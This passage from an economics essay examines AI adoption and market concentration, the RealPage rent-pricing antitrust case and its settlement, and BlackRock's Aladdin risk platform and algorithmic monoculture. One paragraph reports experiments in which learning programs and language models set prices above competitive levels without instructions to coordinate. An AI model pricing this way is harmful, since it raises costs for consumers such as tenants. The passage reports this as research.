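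In the model, markups can also keep rising while concentration falls. A firm's markup depends on how many customers it loses when it raises its price. If a 1 per cent price rise reduces its sales by σ per cent, the most profitable ratio of price to cost is σ/(σ − 1). Firooz and colleagues set σ at 7.21 for a firm of standard size, which gives a markup of 16 per cent. They assume that larger firms lose fewer customers, so for a firm with twice the output, σ is about 6.1 and the markup is about 20 per cent.

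When AI itself gets cheaper, costs fall for every firm that uses it. These firms pass on only part of the saving, so the average markup of price over cost rises however widely AI spreads. When AI instead becomes easier to adopt, for example because training costs less, the average markup eventually falls as small firms with low markups gain market share. Markups have kept rising in the data, so Firooz and colleagues infer that cheaper AI has driven most of the spread so far. Concentration could then fall while firms gain more power to set prices, although a markup that rises because costs fall does not mean that customers pay more.

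### Has the United States passed the turning point?

After fitting the model to American data, Firooz and colleagues found that concentration peaks when about 15 per cent of firms use AI. They put actual use at 18 per cent and conclude that concentration should fall if adoption rises further.

Adoption is close to the estimated turning point. In the fitted model, adoption is 15.2 per cent rather than the 18 per cent, which puts it almost at the peak. If the true turning point were 25 per cent, wider use would increase concentration for some time.

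The 18 per cent figure comes from a US Census Bureau survey covering November 2025 to January 2026, which Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Firms using AI employed 32 per cent of workers, which implies the average user had about twice as many staff as the average non-user. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50 to 60 per cent used AI. Firms overall expected adoption to reach 22 per cent within six months.

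Of the firms that used AI, 57 per cent used it in no more than three business functions, most often sales and marketing. The survey counts a firm as a user even if only one person there drafts advertisements with a chatbot, whereas a user in the model has paid to reorganise its production around AI. Other surveys, with different questions and samples, put adoption at 70 per cent or more. It is therefore hard to say where the country stands relative to the model's 15 per cent.

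Adoption is also a poor guide to returns. Executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues thought AI had raised output per worker by 1.8 per cent in 2025. But the changes in revenue and staffing that they attributed to AI implied gains of only about 0.8 per cent in finance and other highly skilled services, and 0.4 per cent in manufacturing, construction and less skilled services. Baslandze and colleagues think some of the benefit has yet to show up in revenue, and the executives expected larger gains in 2026. Still, the 2025 gains were probably too small to have changed a typical firm's market share much by the end of that year.

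The prediction could fail for several reasons even if adoption keeps growing. One is that firms may not share their data. Firooz and colleagues ran a version of the model in which firms improve AI with their own records, and concentration still rose and then fell. But that version assumes that every firm also sells its data to AI makers in a competitive market. A chain that kept its till records to itself would have a bigger advantage. The model also fixes the number of firms producing goods and leaves out takeovers, though a large company can buy a promising rival. *Competition in the age of AI* (2026), from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, finds that large incumbents frequently acquire AI start-ups. It also finds no significant increase in market power among firms that adopted AI other than generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

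### More small firms, but do they win customers?

The model has no new firms, so it can't be used to test whether AI helps people start businesses. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as "Co-founder"*, studied this question using data on more than 12 million companies registered in China between 2021 and 2024. They divided the country into cells of about 5 square kilometres and identified those where someone had filed an AI patent between 2010 and 2019. People there presumably knew more about AI and could make better use of the tools that followed ChatGPT's release. Cai and colleagues then compared these cells with others in the same city, before and after the release.

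The cells with AI patents gained about five more new firms per quarter than the others. Nationwide, this comes to about 51,000 extra firms a quarter, or 6 per cent of all new registrations. All of the increase came from small firms, with registered capital below 1 million yuan, while registrations of larger firms fell. Founders were more often people who had not recently started a company, and they had fewer co-investors. When Cai and colleagues used patents unrelated to AI instead, the effect largely disappeared, so local inventiveness in general doesn't seem to explain it.

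The national total of extra firms is less certain than the difference between neighbouring cells, because some founders may have registered in an AI-rich district instead of the one next door. Adding up the differences would then overstate the total. A registered company may also have no customers, so more new firms do not necessarily make an industry less concentrated.

Lu, Phillips and Yang (2024), in *The Impact of Cloud Computing and AI on Industry Dynamics and Concentration*, also studied China, but found that AI had no effect on entry, helped large firms stay in business and raised concentration. They found that cloud computing, which lets firms rent computers over the internet, increased entry and lowered concentration. Cai and colleagues did not measure concentration, so the two papers do not necessarily conflict on it. They do differ on entry, perhaps because Cai and colleagues looked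 specifically at generative AI, which a founder can use without technical training.

*Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (Kim, Kang and Song, 2026) examined 160,000 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present new digital products and users vote on them. Launches rose from 29,326 in 2022 to 41,169 in 2023 and had nearly doubled by 2025. By then, launches by people working alone had grown almost 90 per cent more than launches by teams. Most solo products were brief experiments, with 97 per cent receiving no update on the site within a year, up from 95 per cent.

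Teams' share of all launches fell by 2 percentage points, but their share of the daily top ten rose from 50 to 53 per cent. Teams of five or more gained the most. AI has made it easier to launch a product, but there are still only ten places a day, so a new product's chance of reaching one has fallen from about one in eight in 2022 to closer to one in sixteen. Votes on one website are a poor substitute for sales, though, and a successful team of five is not a dominant company. Kim and colleagues show that working alone has limits, but not whether established firms are safe from newcomers.

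### National shares and local choice

Firooz and colleagues, like Babina and colleagues, measured concentration across the whole United States, but people usually buy groceries or haircuts near home. Suppose a national hardware chain opens a shop in a town that had only one hardware store. The chain's national share rises, but the town's customers now have two shops. If the two split sales equally, the town's concentration index falls from 10,000 to 5,000. Local concentration could also rise, as in Independence, Iowa, where local shops closed after Walmart arrived. The data on listed companies also distort the measurements because they assign each company to one main industry, even if it sells in several.

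We therefore cannot tell from these figures whether AI has left people in a particular town with more or fewer sellers. Cai and colleagues have detailed local data on registrations but not on sales.

### Many small firms using the same few tools

Even if AI helps many small firms start up, they may all depend on one supplier of a popular AI model. That supplier could raise the price or change the terms for all of them at once. The index would not show this dependence, as with the hauliers who shared a dispatch program.

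Small firms may be more exposed than large ones if AI suppliers worsen their terms. Baslandze and colleagues found that large companies spend money on hardware and on adapting AI to their own needs, as well as on subscriptions. A small firm that only subscribes has less to fall back on, though it may be able to switch suppliers quickly if it has not built its work around its current one.

Firooz and colleagues assume that new AI makers can enter the market whenever there is a profit to be made, which helps keep the price down for small users. The OECD reports that the number of companies developing language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding grew from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, but it still calls the market highly oligopolistic, meaning that a few firms dominate it. Athey and Scott Morton, in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, treat the effect of suppliers'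 market power on the firms that buy AI as a subject that still needs research. Measuring that effect would require records of which AI each firm uses and what it would cost to switch, which a count of company registrations doesn't include.

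## RealPage: rents set with competitors' data

Rental housing is one American market where researchers have worked out which firms use the same software. By 2019 nearly all the large landlords that priced flats by algorithm were customers of RealPage, a Texas company. Its programs recommended rents using private data from competing landlords, and in August 2024 the US Justice Department sued it, alleging that it weakened competition between them. RealPage settled in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing, so the allegations never went to trial. Economists have found signs that the software raised rents above the competitive level, but also that it cut them faster in a recession.

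### How the software produced a rent

RealPage sells three pricing products: YieldStar, its successor AI Revenue Management (AIRM), and Lease Rent Options (LRO), which it bought from a competitor in 2017. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the settlement to the court, YieldStar and AIRM took data from the programs landlords use to collect rent and manage leases. The data covered rental applications, newly signed leases, renewal offers, tenants' replies to those offers, and expected occupancy. Willow Bridge, a landlord that manages more than 240,000 flats, supplied such data daily, according to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on the Willow Bridge settlement.

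AIRM contains three forecasting models. One estimates how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for a flat in a particular building. The other two estimate how likely a current tenant is to renew, one before the landlord approves a renewal offer and one after. AIRM combined these forecasts with other inputs, including competitors' data, and recommended a rent for each floor plan. Willow Bridge's staff reviewed the recommendations every day.

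Fixed rules, which RealPage called guardrails, could override the forecasts. Competitors' data determined a minimum and a maximum for each rent, and the government alleged that the program could exceed the maximum but not go below the minimum. If the range was $1,400 to $1,700, for example, the program would recommend $1,400 even when the forecasts pointed to $1,350, but it could recommend $1,750 when they pointed to $1,750. Another rule raised the recommended rent once a floor plan had reached its target occupancy.

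Landlords could also let the software apply its recommendations automatically. RealPage's pricing advisers helped them with the settings, and the government alleged that competing landlords discussed pricing strategy and private market data at user meetings. Prosecutors quoted RealPage and landlords as saying of the software that a rising tide lifts all ships.

Only part of this system was AI. AIRM's forecasts came from trained models, but a programmer could have written the floor and ceiling rules decades ago. LRO used figures that each landlord entered, which sometimes included private information about competitors.

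### Two landlords and a rent cut

Suppose two landlords each own 100 similar flats on the same street, and each must set rent at either $1,500 or $1,400. The table shows how many flats the first landlord lets and how much rent she collects each month.

| | Her rival charges $1,500 | Her rival charges $1,400 |
|---|---|---|
| She charges $1,500 | 90 flats, $135,000 | 80 flats, $120,000 |
| She charges $1,400 | 100 flats, $140,000 | 93 flats, $130,200 |

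Each landlord takes in more money by charging $1,400 than $1,500, whatever the other does. So both cut their rents, and each collects $130,200 instead of the $135,000 each would have collected had neither cut. Tenants pay $100 less, and six more households find a flat. But a program that maximised the landlords' combined revenue would recommend $1,500 to both, and they would never have to speak to each other.

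Pooled data can also protect the higher rent indirectly, by helping landlords notice a rival's rent cut sooner. The first landlord gains $5,000 a month from her cut until her rival matches it, after which she is $4,800 a month worse off than before she cut. The cut pays well if he takes a year to notice, but if his software picks up her new leases the next day, she gains almost nothing and may not bother. Private data are especially useful for detecting discounts such as a free month, which a rival may not be able to see in an advertisement.

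The software has another benefit that doesn't depend on competitors. Suppose a nearby factory closes, and the first landlord can now let only 80 flats at $1,500 but could let 95 at $1,400. Cutting the rent would raise her takings from $120,000 to $133,000. A manager who goes by last year's rent might not realise this for months, but a program that tracks the landlord's own applications and vacancies could show it within days. In a boom, the program would help her raise the rent sooner.

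Landlords bought both gains in one product, so higher profits after adopting it do not show which of the two was responsible.

### What happened to rents

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, separated the two effects by looking at recessions. They used old industry surveys, press releases and social media profiles to work out which management companies had pricing software. They then matched this information to rents and occupancy in more than 37,000 buildings in 50 metropolitan areas between 2005 and 2019, and compared buildings of similar quality in the same area with and without the software.

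Landlords who used the software charged lower rents than non-users and filled more of their flats during the recession of 2008 to 2010, but charged higher rents and had more empty flats during the recovery of 2014 to 2016. The recession result is strong evidence that the software made rents follow demand more closely, because landlords who were only coordinating to keep rents high would not have charged less than non-users. The recovery result could reflect either coordination or closer tracking of demand.

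Calder-Wang and Kim looked for coordination by comparing neighbourhoods. Buildings using the software had higher rents and lower occupancy where more of their neighbours used the same program. The number of neighbours using the other program made no clear difference. If the software only helped landlords respond to demand, users' rents and occupancy should have moved in the same direction where more landlords used it. However, higher costs in some neighbourhoods could produce the same pattern.

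Finally, they modelled how tenants in ten cities choose between flats, and tested whether rents looked more like those of landlords who each maximise their own profit or those of landlords who maximise the joint profit of everyone using the same program. Joint-profit maximisation fitted the rents better for YieldStar users, and for LRO users before RealPage bought LRO. They found no significant sign of coordination between the two groups. The test was inconclusive for the period after the purchase, perhaps because RealPage kept the two databases separate.

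Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that joint pricing raised monthly rent by $25 per flat in 2019, across about 4.2 million flats. They put the total at $1.5 billion a year, though their own figures multiply to about $1.3 billion. Slides they presented at a Federal Trade Commission conference six days after the paper's date gave $53 instead of $25. The average rent in their ten cities was $1,431, so the two figures are roughly 2 and 4 per cent of rent. This gap suggests that the estimate depends heavily on modelling choices. They also stress that they never saw the algorithms and that the result is "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing".

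The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) gives a higher estimate, $70 a month or 4 per cent of rent, and $3.8 billion in total for 2023. But the Council assumed that users of the software coordinated their rents and calculated what this would cost. According to the White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024), it took its two main figures from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's work. If one building raises its rent by 1 per cent, it loses 4.79 per cent of its demand. If every building in the city does so, they lose only 1.93 per cent, because tenants have fewer places to go. For a group of landlords with a share *s* of the flats, the Council drew a straight line between the two:

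loss of demand = 4.79 − 2.86*s*.

The pricing rule from the model of AI adoption, σ/(σ − 1), gives a rough estimate of the effect on rents. A building acting alone would charge 1.26 times its costs. If a quarter of the flats used the software, the loss would fall to about 4.08 per cent and the most profitable rent would rise to 1.33 times costs, an increase of about 5 per cent. If half the flats used it, the increase would be about 13 per cent. According to the newsletter Popular Information, the Council reported that RealPage's software priced more than half the multi-family flats in some cities, including Atlanta and Dallas. RealPage complained that the Council had never contacted it, according to Axios' *Pricing software adds billions to rental costs, White House says* (2024).

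*Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration* (2026) reviews three studies and describes them as a well-supported consensus that the software raises rents above competitive levels. That description is too strong if the Council's estimate is counted as separate evidence, because that estimate depends on Calder-Wang and Kim's.

*Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a draft paper by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), points out that shared information can change rents without collusion. A landlord who learns that her rivals are almost full may raise her own rent purely in her own interest. The paper proposes a way to estimate how much of a rent increase this could explain.

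An article published by PYMNTS, based on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, argues that landlords gain little from coordinating because the number of flats is fixed. It adds that a landlord acting alone might leave a flat empty for a while, because letting it now means giving up the chance of a better rent later. More vacancies alone are therefore weak evidence of coordination.

### What the settlement changed

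The Justice Department's three main claims were that RealPage and landlords had unlawfully shared sensitive information, that they had agreed to use software that aligned the landlords' rents, and that RealPage had monopolised the market for such software. It argued that other suppliers could not compete in that market without collecting the same kind of private data.

Under the settlement, RealPage's software may generally use only the owner's private data and publicly available data to recommend a rent. To train its models, RealPage may use other private data if they are at least 12 months old and do not come from a lease still in force. It may not train on rents, except for renewal offers in one model. Its current models can distinguish between states but not between smaller areas, and any new model it trains on private data must treat the whole country alike.

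RealPage may still borrow data from another owner in a different metropolitan area if a building has less than two years of records and its owner has no comparable building. It may not use the same borrowed data for competing owners in one area. RealPage may also make limited use of market surveys it carried out before 30 September 2024.

RealPage must also let rents fall below the floor by as much as they can rise above the ceiling, and the landlord must choose that percentage. It may not reward landlords for accepting a recommendation or obstruct those who want to reject one. Each landlord must set its own terms for accepting recommendations automatically. A monitor will check compliance for three years, which may be extended by 18 months, and the government can inspect the code. Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press that RealPage paid no damages, and the Department of Justice's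 *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) contains no admission.

The court approved the judgment in May 2026. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026), published on 18 May, called the approval preliminary in its summary, despite the headline. The next day, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reported that the judge had signed off. A Department of Justice filing of 6 July (2026) described the judgment as already entered. The judgment lasts seven years, but the department can end it after four.

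Critics thought the deal was too lenient on RealPage. One told Common Dreams that it "gives a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy" (*'Terrible for Renters'*, 2025). Gail Slater, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the relief was as good as any the department would get (Reuters, *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting*, 2025).

### The landlords, the states and the tenants

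The government had added six property managers to its case in January 2025. Cortland settled the same day and others followed, according to the docket on the Department of Justice's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. RealPage, Inc* page. Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 flats, settled in August 2025, and the judge approved its agreement in March 2026, according to Courthouse News. LivCor settled with the department in December 2025, and the court entered its $7 million settlement with nine states in June 2026, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). Willow Bridge agreed terms in July 2026. It may keep its own pricing program, but the program may not pool data from different owners, even if they are all its clients.

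RealPage still faces state antitrust lawsuits. On 1 October 2026, Perlman reported in *DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't End States' Antitrust Claims* that the North Carolina court had refused to dismiss the states' claims. A New Jersey judge has allowed that state's case to continue against RealPage and most of the landlords it accuses. The District of Columbia obtained $1.4 million from two landlords (Brown, 2026, *D.C. Wins $1.4 Million Settlement in RealPage Rent-Fixing Case*), but a judge has cancelled the March 2027 date for its trial against RealPage and others. Five attorneys general can seek fines and court orders, but the tenants' own settlements bar them from claiming damages on behalf of residents (Koenig, 2026, *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*).

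Tenants had begun suing in 2022, and their cases against RealPage and about 50 landlords ended up in one federal court in Tennessee. The court judged the alleged conspiracy under the rule of reason, which requires weighing the actual effects on competition, and not as ordinary price fixing, which is illegal whatever its effects. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) lists the court's reasons: landlords had joined at different times and had not communicated directly, they had not handed all their pricing to the algorithm, nothing enforced the arrangement, and the technology was new.

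In October 2026 the court gave final approval to settlements worth about $360 million (Monterose, 2026, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*). About 40 companies are paying, and all deny wrongdoing. The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, does not list RealPage among the settling defendants. The settlements cover tenants who paid rent between October 2018 and November 2025, a period of about seven years, but $360 million is less than four months of the extra rent at Calder-Wang and Kim's lower estimate.

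### Could landlords coordinate with public data?

The settlement targets private data. If a pricing program can keep rents high using nothing but advertised rents, much of the problem would remain.

In some experiments, pricing programs have learned to charge high prices without pooled data. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) put simple learning programs in a simulated market, where each had data on past prices and was designed only to raise its own profit. The programs had no instructions to coordinate, but they settled on prices above the competitive level. When one undercut another, its rival charged low prices for a while before both gradually returned to high ones. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) got similar results with language models, and found that small changes in the wording of the instructions could change prices substantially.

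There is less evidence from real markets. Calder-Wang and Kim cite Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), who studied German petrol stations that had adopted pricing software. Prices rose where two stations competed but not where a station had no local rival. If the software had merely helped stations to price better, prices at the isolated stations should have changed too. Calder-Wang and Kim also cite other economists who doubt that programs could often learn to collude in practice, where conditions are messier than in a simulation.

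The LRO result also complicates the case for a remedy that focuses on pooled private data. LRO had no access to YieldStar's database, yet its users' rents also looked like joint pricing. Using the same program may be enough for landlords to coordinate, or they may have typed in enough private information about each other to do so. The test may also be picking up something other than coordination.

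Public data are less complete than the data RealPage had. An advertisement gives the asking rent, but usually not the rent on a signed lease, the terms of a renewal or how many tenants are about to leave. In the two-landlord example, each landlord would again need time to discover the other's hidden discount. I therefore expect the settlement to weaken any coordination, but not necessarily end it.

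Lawmakers have struggled to draw the line between public and private data. New York banned landlords from following rent recommendations from software that performs a "coordinating function", whichever kind of data it used. Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York's Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026) explains that a federal judge temporarily blocked that part of the law in September 2026. She held that it probably restricted more speech than necessary, because it would also apply to a consultant who analysed public rents. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (2026) notes that she called the decision a "close call", and New York has asked her to reconsider.

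New Jersey's law, which takes effect in July 2027, covers competitors' private data and treats any data that is not free as private. Under Willow Bridge's federal settlement, a paid subscription does not by itself make data private. Data from a commercial listing service that a landlord pays for could therefore be private under New Jersey's law but public under the settlement.

### RealPage's defence

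RealPage's supporters argue that landlords can decline its recommendations, that its software has too few users to affect market rents, and that rents are high because there are too few homes.

Landlords could decline RealPage's recommendations, as Rico reported, but this matters less if they seldom did. New Jersey alleges that all but one of the landlords it sued largely ceded their pricing decisions to RealPage (Koenig, 2026, *RealPage And Most Landlords Must Face NJ's Antitrust Claims*). The Tennessee court, however, thought the landlords in its case had not fully delegated those decisions. Dahl's comparison would require records of what landlords planned to charge before they saw the recommendation.

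RealPage's own figures imply that its software prices about 10 per cent of all rented homes in American metropolitan areas. Calder-Wang and Kim found a similar share of all rental housing in 2019, but 30 per cent of flats in buildings with at least 20 flats. For a tenant looking in a large modern block, the share is closer to 30 per cent, and in some cities it is much higher.

A shortage of homes largely explains high rents, but coordination between landlords could still raise them further. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025) opposed a ban on rent-setting software in Portland and urged the city to build more homes instead. The Council of Economic Advisers also regards the shortage as the root cause of high housing costs. An effect of 2 to 4 per cent is too small to explain why rents are high. However, a shortage may make coordination easier, since tenants have fewer alternatives.

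### Who gained power?

If Calder-Wang and Kim are right, landlords using the same program collectively gained some power over tenants, because they could charge more than each could have charged alone. None of them had to buy a competitor's buildings, so an index based on ownership would not have shown the change.

RealPage gained a different kind of power, because it chose the guardrails and decided how the program used all its clients' data. After buying LRO, it had more than 80 per cent of the market for such software. A mistake in its model could also have affected many landlords at once, a risk that matters more in finance. But its power over landlords was limited. Greystar agreed to stop using RealPage to set rents, and Willow Bridge has its own program, so at least the largest managers can leave. Smaller ones may find it harder, especially if they also keep their leases and accounts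 on RealPage's software.

A landlord who disliked the software's recommendations could reject them or switch suppliers. Tenants had fewer options, because one who moved to escape a high rent in Atlanta or Dallas had a good chance of ending up in another flat priced by the same software.

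## BlackRock's Aladdin: one risk system for many investors

BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, invests other people's money for a fee. It built a system called Aladdin to run its own portfolios, and now also sells access to it to pension funds, insurers and rival asset managers. According to *Aladdin (BlackRock)*, an online encyclopedia article, the system began on a single workstation in 1988, and BlackRock started offering it to clients in 2000.

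Critics worry that BlackRock can see what its rivals own, that too many investors now judge risk the same way, and that governments have come to rely on the company. Each would be a different kind of power and needs its own evidence.

### What a client pays for

Aladdin keeps one record of everything a client owns. Without it, a pension fund might have its shares in one system, its bonds in another and its private investments in a spreadsheet. Kirby-Tibbits and Schmit's marketing piece for Aladdin, *Why whole-portfolio visibility matters in fast-moving markets*, uses data centres as an example. A fund might own shares in a company that rents out data centres, bonds from a power company that supplies them, and a stake in an infrastructure fund that builds them. If each is 4 per cent of the portfolio, none looks alarming on its own, but together they make 12 per cent of the portfolio dependent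 on demand for data centres.

The system then estimates how much the client could lose. It breaks each holding down into risk factors, such as interest rates. BlackRock's *Navigate risk and performance with precision* puts the number of factors at 5,000. A stress test estimates the effect of a particular shock. If an insurer holds $1 billion of bonds that lose about 7 per cent of their value for each percentage-point rise in interest rates, the test would show a loss of roughly $140 million from a two-point rise. Aladdin can also simulate thousands of random futures. If 500 out of 10,000 simulated years end with a loss of more than $80 million, the estimated chance of such a loss is 5 per cent.

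Clients can trade, keep their accounts and check compliance on the same platform. For example, if a pension fund's rules limit risky bonds to 5 per cent of its portfolio, the software can warn staff when the fund gets close to the limit.

Few investors could afford to build all this. BlackRock says 5,500 engineers, financial modellers and data specialists support Aladdin, and it can spread their cost over hundreds of clients. In Institutional Investor's *Can Anyone Bury BlackRock*, one portfolio manager said her employer preferred Aladdin to two other systems because it covered every type of bond they held. BlackRock also says insurers like having their portfolio managers, chief executive and accountants work from the same figures. Franklin Templeton, a competing asset manager, chose Aladdin in July 2024, according to BlackRock's *Investment solutions for asset managers*.

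Most of this is statistics and database software. BlackRock added a generative AI assistant in 2023 and, in 2025, a tool that drafts portfolio commentary for financial advisers. *BlackRock Aladdin prioritizing semantic layer for agentic AI* (Natale, 2026) reported in September that the company was still spending a lot of time defining what its data mean before giving AI a wider range of tasks.

### How much money is on the system?

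The best-known figure, $21.6 trillion, comes from a Financial Times investigation in early 2020. According to Finadium's summary, the newspaper used public documents and first-hand accounts to add up the assets of only a third of Aladdin's 240 clients. Those assets were equivalent to 10 per cent of the world's stocks and bonds. In 2017, BlackRock had given a figure of $18 trillion for more than 85 asset managers, according to Markets Media's *BlackRock Pushes Aladdin* (2017).

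A more recent figure, about $25 trillion in December 2025, has no reliable source. *Aladdin (BlackRock)* attributes it to BlackRock, but the Amazon press release it cites, *BlackRock partners with AWS to deliver Aladdin on secure scalable cloud infrastructure* (2025), does not contain it. The technology section of BlackRock's annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*) gives revenue and types of client but no total for assets. If anything, $25 trillion looks low, because the 2020 count left out two thirds of the clients and BlackRock's own managed assets grew by 62 per cent between the end of 2020 and the end of 2025.

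BlackRock doesn't control all the assets that Aladdin analyses. It managed $14.0 trillion for clients at the end of 2025, and Euronews' *BlackRock tops $15tn* (2026) put the figure above $15 trillion by July. BlackRock decides what to buy and sell with this money, within limits its clients set. Its managed total excludes assets for which it only provides risk analysis. If Vanguard analyses a bond on Aladdin, Vanguard still decides whether to sell it. Adding the assets BlackRock manages to those Aladdin analyses would count some money twice, because BlackRock runs its own portfolios on Aladdin.

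Aladdin has also brought in less money than BlackRock hoped. In 2017 its chief executive, Larry Fink, predicted that Aladdin and related services would grow from 7 to 30 per cent of revenue within five years. In 2025 technology and subscriptions earned $2.0 billion, about 8 per cent of revenue, even after BlackRock bought a large data company. Revenue is a poor measure of Aladdin's importance to its users, though, because they pay very little compared with the trillions they manage on it.

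### What BlackRock can see

Aladdin needs a record of a portfolio's holdings to value it. BlackRock runs the platform and hosts its clients' data, partly on computers rented from Microsoft and Amazon, so it could technically learn what competitors that use Aladdin own. Markets Media reported in 2017 that some people questioned whether asset managers should put their data on a rival's system.

BlackRock's fund managers could benefit from such information. If they knew that an insurer was about to sell $2 billion of one company's bonds, they could sell their own first, before the price fell. The insurer would then get less for its bonds.

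BlackRock says in its annual report that it has information barriers, which are rules and technical limits that keep confidential information from staff who could trade on it. It says it spends considerable resources on controls to prevent breaches, but can't guarantee that the controls will work. BlackRock also says it doesn't trade for its own profit in ways that could conflict with its clients' interests. This removes only part of the conflict of interest, because BlackRock invests for some clients who compete with the clients that rent Aladdin.

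No one has documented a case of BlackRock using an Aladdin client's data to trade against that client or win its customers. Misuse would be hard to detect from outside, so the absence of known cases is weaker evidence than a clean audit would be. But BlackRock has a strong reason not to misuse the data, since rivals that use Aladdin would probably leave if they caught it. Aladdin also differs from RealPage's software, which used competitors' private data to recommend rents. Aladdin's simulations rely on historical data, and no one has shown that they use one client's holdings to advise another.

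### When many investors use the same model

Aladdin could influence markets even if BlackRock never looked at a client's data, because investors who rely on the same risk model can make the same errors at the same time. This reliance of many decision makers on one model is called algorithmic monoculture, a term borrowed from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's crop if every farmer plants the same variety.

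Imagine ten fund managers, each with a model that misses a certain kind of risk one time in ten. If their models are independent, the chance that all ten miss it together is

0.1¹⁰ = 0.0000000001,

or one in ten billion. If they share one model, the chance is one in ten. On average, one manager in ten misses the risk in either case, so no individual manager would notice a difference. The market would, because ten managers who discover the same mistake on the same day may all try to sell at once, with few buyers left.

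Improving the shared model makes failures rarer without making them independent. If the model missed the risk only one time in fifty, each manager would be five times safer than before, but all ten would still fail together one time in fifty.

Splitting Aladdin into ten competing systems wouldn't necessarily make their errors independent either. If all ten bought data from the same supplier, and a fault in that data hid a risk one time in a hundred, they would all miss it together at least that often. BlackRock says in its annual report that it can't verify the accuracy of the data sets it buys, and that there may be few alternatives to some suppliers.

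Unlike these ten managers, real investors can respond differently to the same estimate. A life insurer that plans to hold a bond for 20 years may ignore a price drop that forces a hedge fund to sell. Shared estimates are most dangerous when investors also have similar rules, such as a requirement to sell once estimated losses pass a limit. Most positions on Aladdin are in bonds, which can be hard to sell quickly.

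The Los Angeles County Employees' Retirement Association, a pension fund then worth $58 billion, gave "groupthink" as one reason for declining Aladdin's risk tools in January 2020. Some investors can protect themselves this way, but one fund's refusal can't protect the market. Testing whether Aladdin makes investors move together would require comparing its users with similar non-users in a crisis, as Calder-Wang and Kim did with landlords.

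### A more accurate model can lead to worse decisions

A shared system can make decisions worse overall even when it is more accurate than the separate judgements it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, using a model with no crisis or sudden shock. In the model, two firms hire from the same pool of applicants, and a random draw decides which firm chooses first. Each can rely on its own recruiter or on a ranking program that both firms share. Under fairly general assumptions about errors, there is always a program that is more accurate than the recruiters and that both firms would choose to use, even though they would make better hires overall if neither used it.

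An invented example shows how this can happen. Two firms each hire one of three applicants, two of whom are good and one bad. A recruiter ranks the bad applicant first 20 per cent of the time, second 40 per cent and last 40 per cent. The program does better, ranking the bad applicant first 5 per cent of the time, second 50 per cent and last 45 per cent. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the bad applicant, averaged over the cases where it chooses first and where it chooses second.

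| | The other firm uses its recruiter | The other firm uses the program |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its recruiter | 26% | 29% |
| This firm uses the program | 14.5% | 27.5% |

The program is the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Each firm's chance of a bad hire then rises from 26 to 27.5 per cent.

The loss comes from the second firm to choose. When both firms use the program, the first takes the top name and the second takes the next one on the same list, which is the bad applicant half the time. A recruiter makes more mistakes than the program, but when each firm uses its own recruiter and the first has taken a good applicant, the second firm's recruiter judges the remaining applicants afresh and may avoid the bad one. This happens often enough to outweigh the recruiters' lower accuracy.

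The result doesn't mean that shared models usually make decisions worse. If the program ranked the bad applicant last 90 per cent of the time, both firms would gain. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concluded that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare, though it left the question open for other models. Investing also differs from hiring, because a thousand funds can buy the same bond and change its price, while two firms can't hire the same person. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem shows that better accuracy is not enough to justify a shared system, but it doesn't show whether Aladdin has made investment decisions better or worse.

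### Work for governments

During the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the American central bank, picked BlackRock to manage a $30 billion portfolio from the failed investment bank Bear Stearns. It skipped competitive bidding because it was in a hurry. BlackRock was also one of four managers the Federal Reserve initially hired for its programme to buy mortgage bonds, which reached $1.25 trillion.

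In March 2020, when the pandemic disrupted markets, the New York Fed hired BlackRock again, to buy corporate bonds and exchange-traded funds (funds whose shares trade like those of a company). BlackRock is the largest provider of such funds, so the central bank bought some of BlackRock's own. The company agreed to give back its fees on them, and the contract required a barrier between the staff doing this work and those investing for other clients. The programme held about $14 billion at its peak, and the Fed sold everything in 2021.

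This work gave BlackRock prestige and close contact with officials, which may help it win clients. *Aladdin (BlackRock)* also asserts that information from government contracts flowed into the system, but it gives no source. The Fed decided what the programmes were for and what BlackRock could buy, and it ended the programmes when it wanted to. There is no public evidence that BlackRock changed any of the Fed's decisions, which Dahl's test would require it to have done. The Fed did depend on BlackRock to some extent, since few other firms could have valued $30 billion of complicated mortgage assets at short notice.

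### Sabre: a platform owner that favoured itself

American Airlines once abused its position as the owner of a platform. By the early 1980s, many US travel agents booked flights through Sabre, a computer system that the airline owned. Sabre also listed competitors' flights, but ranked American's favourably. Busy agents booked most flights from the first screen, so a competitor lost passengers when its flight was ranked lower, even if that flight was cheaper or more convenient.

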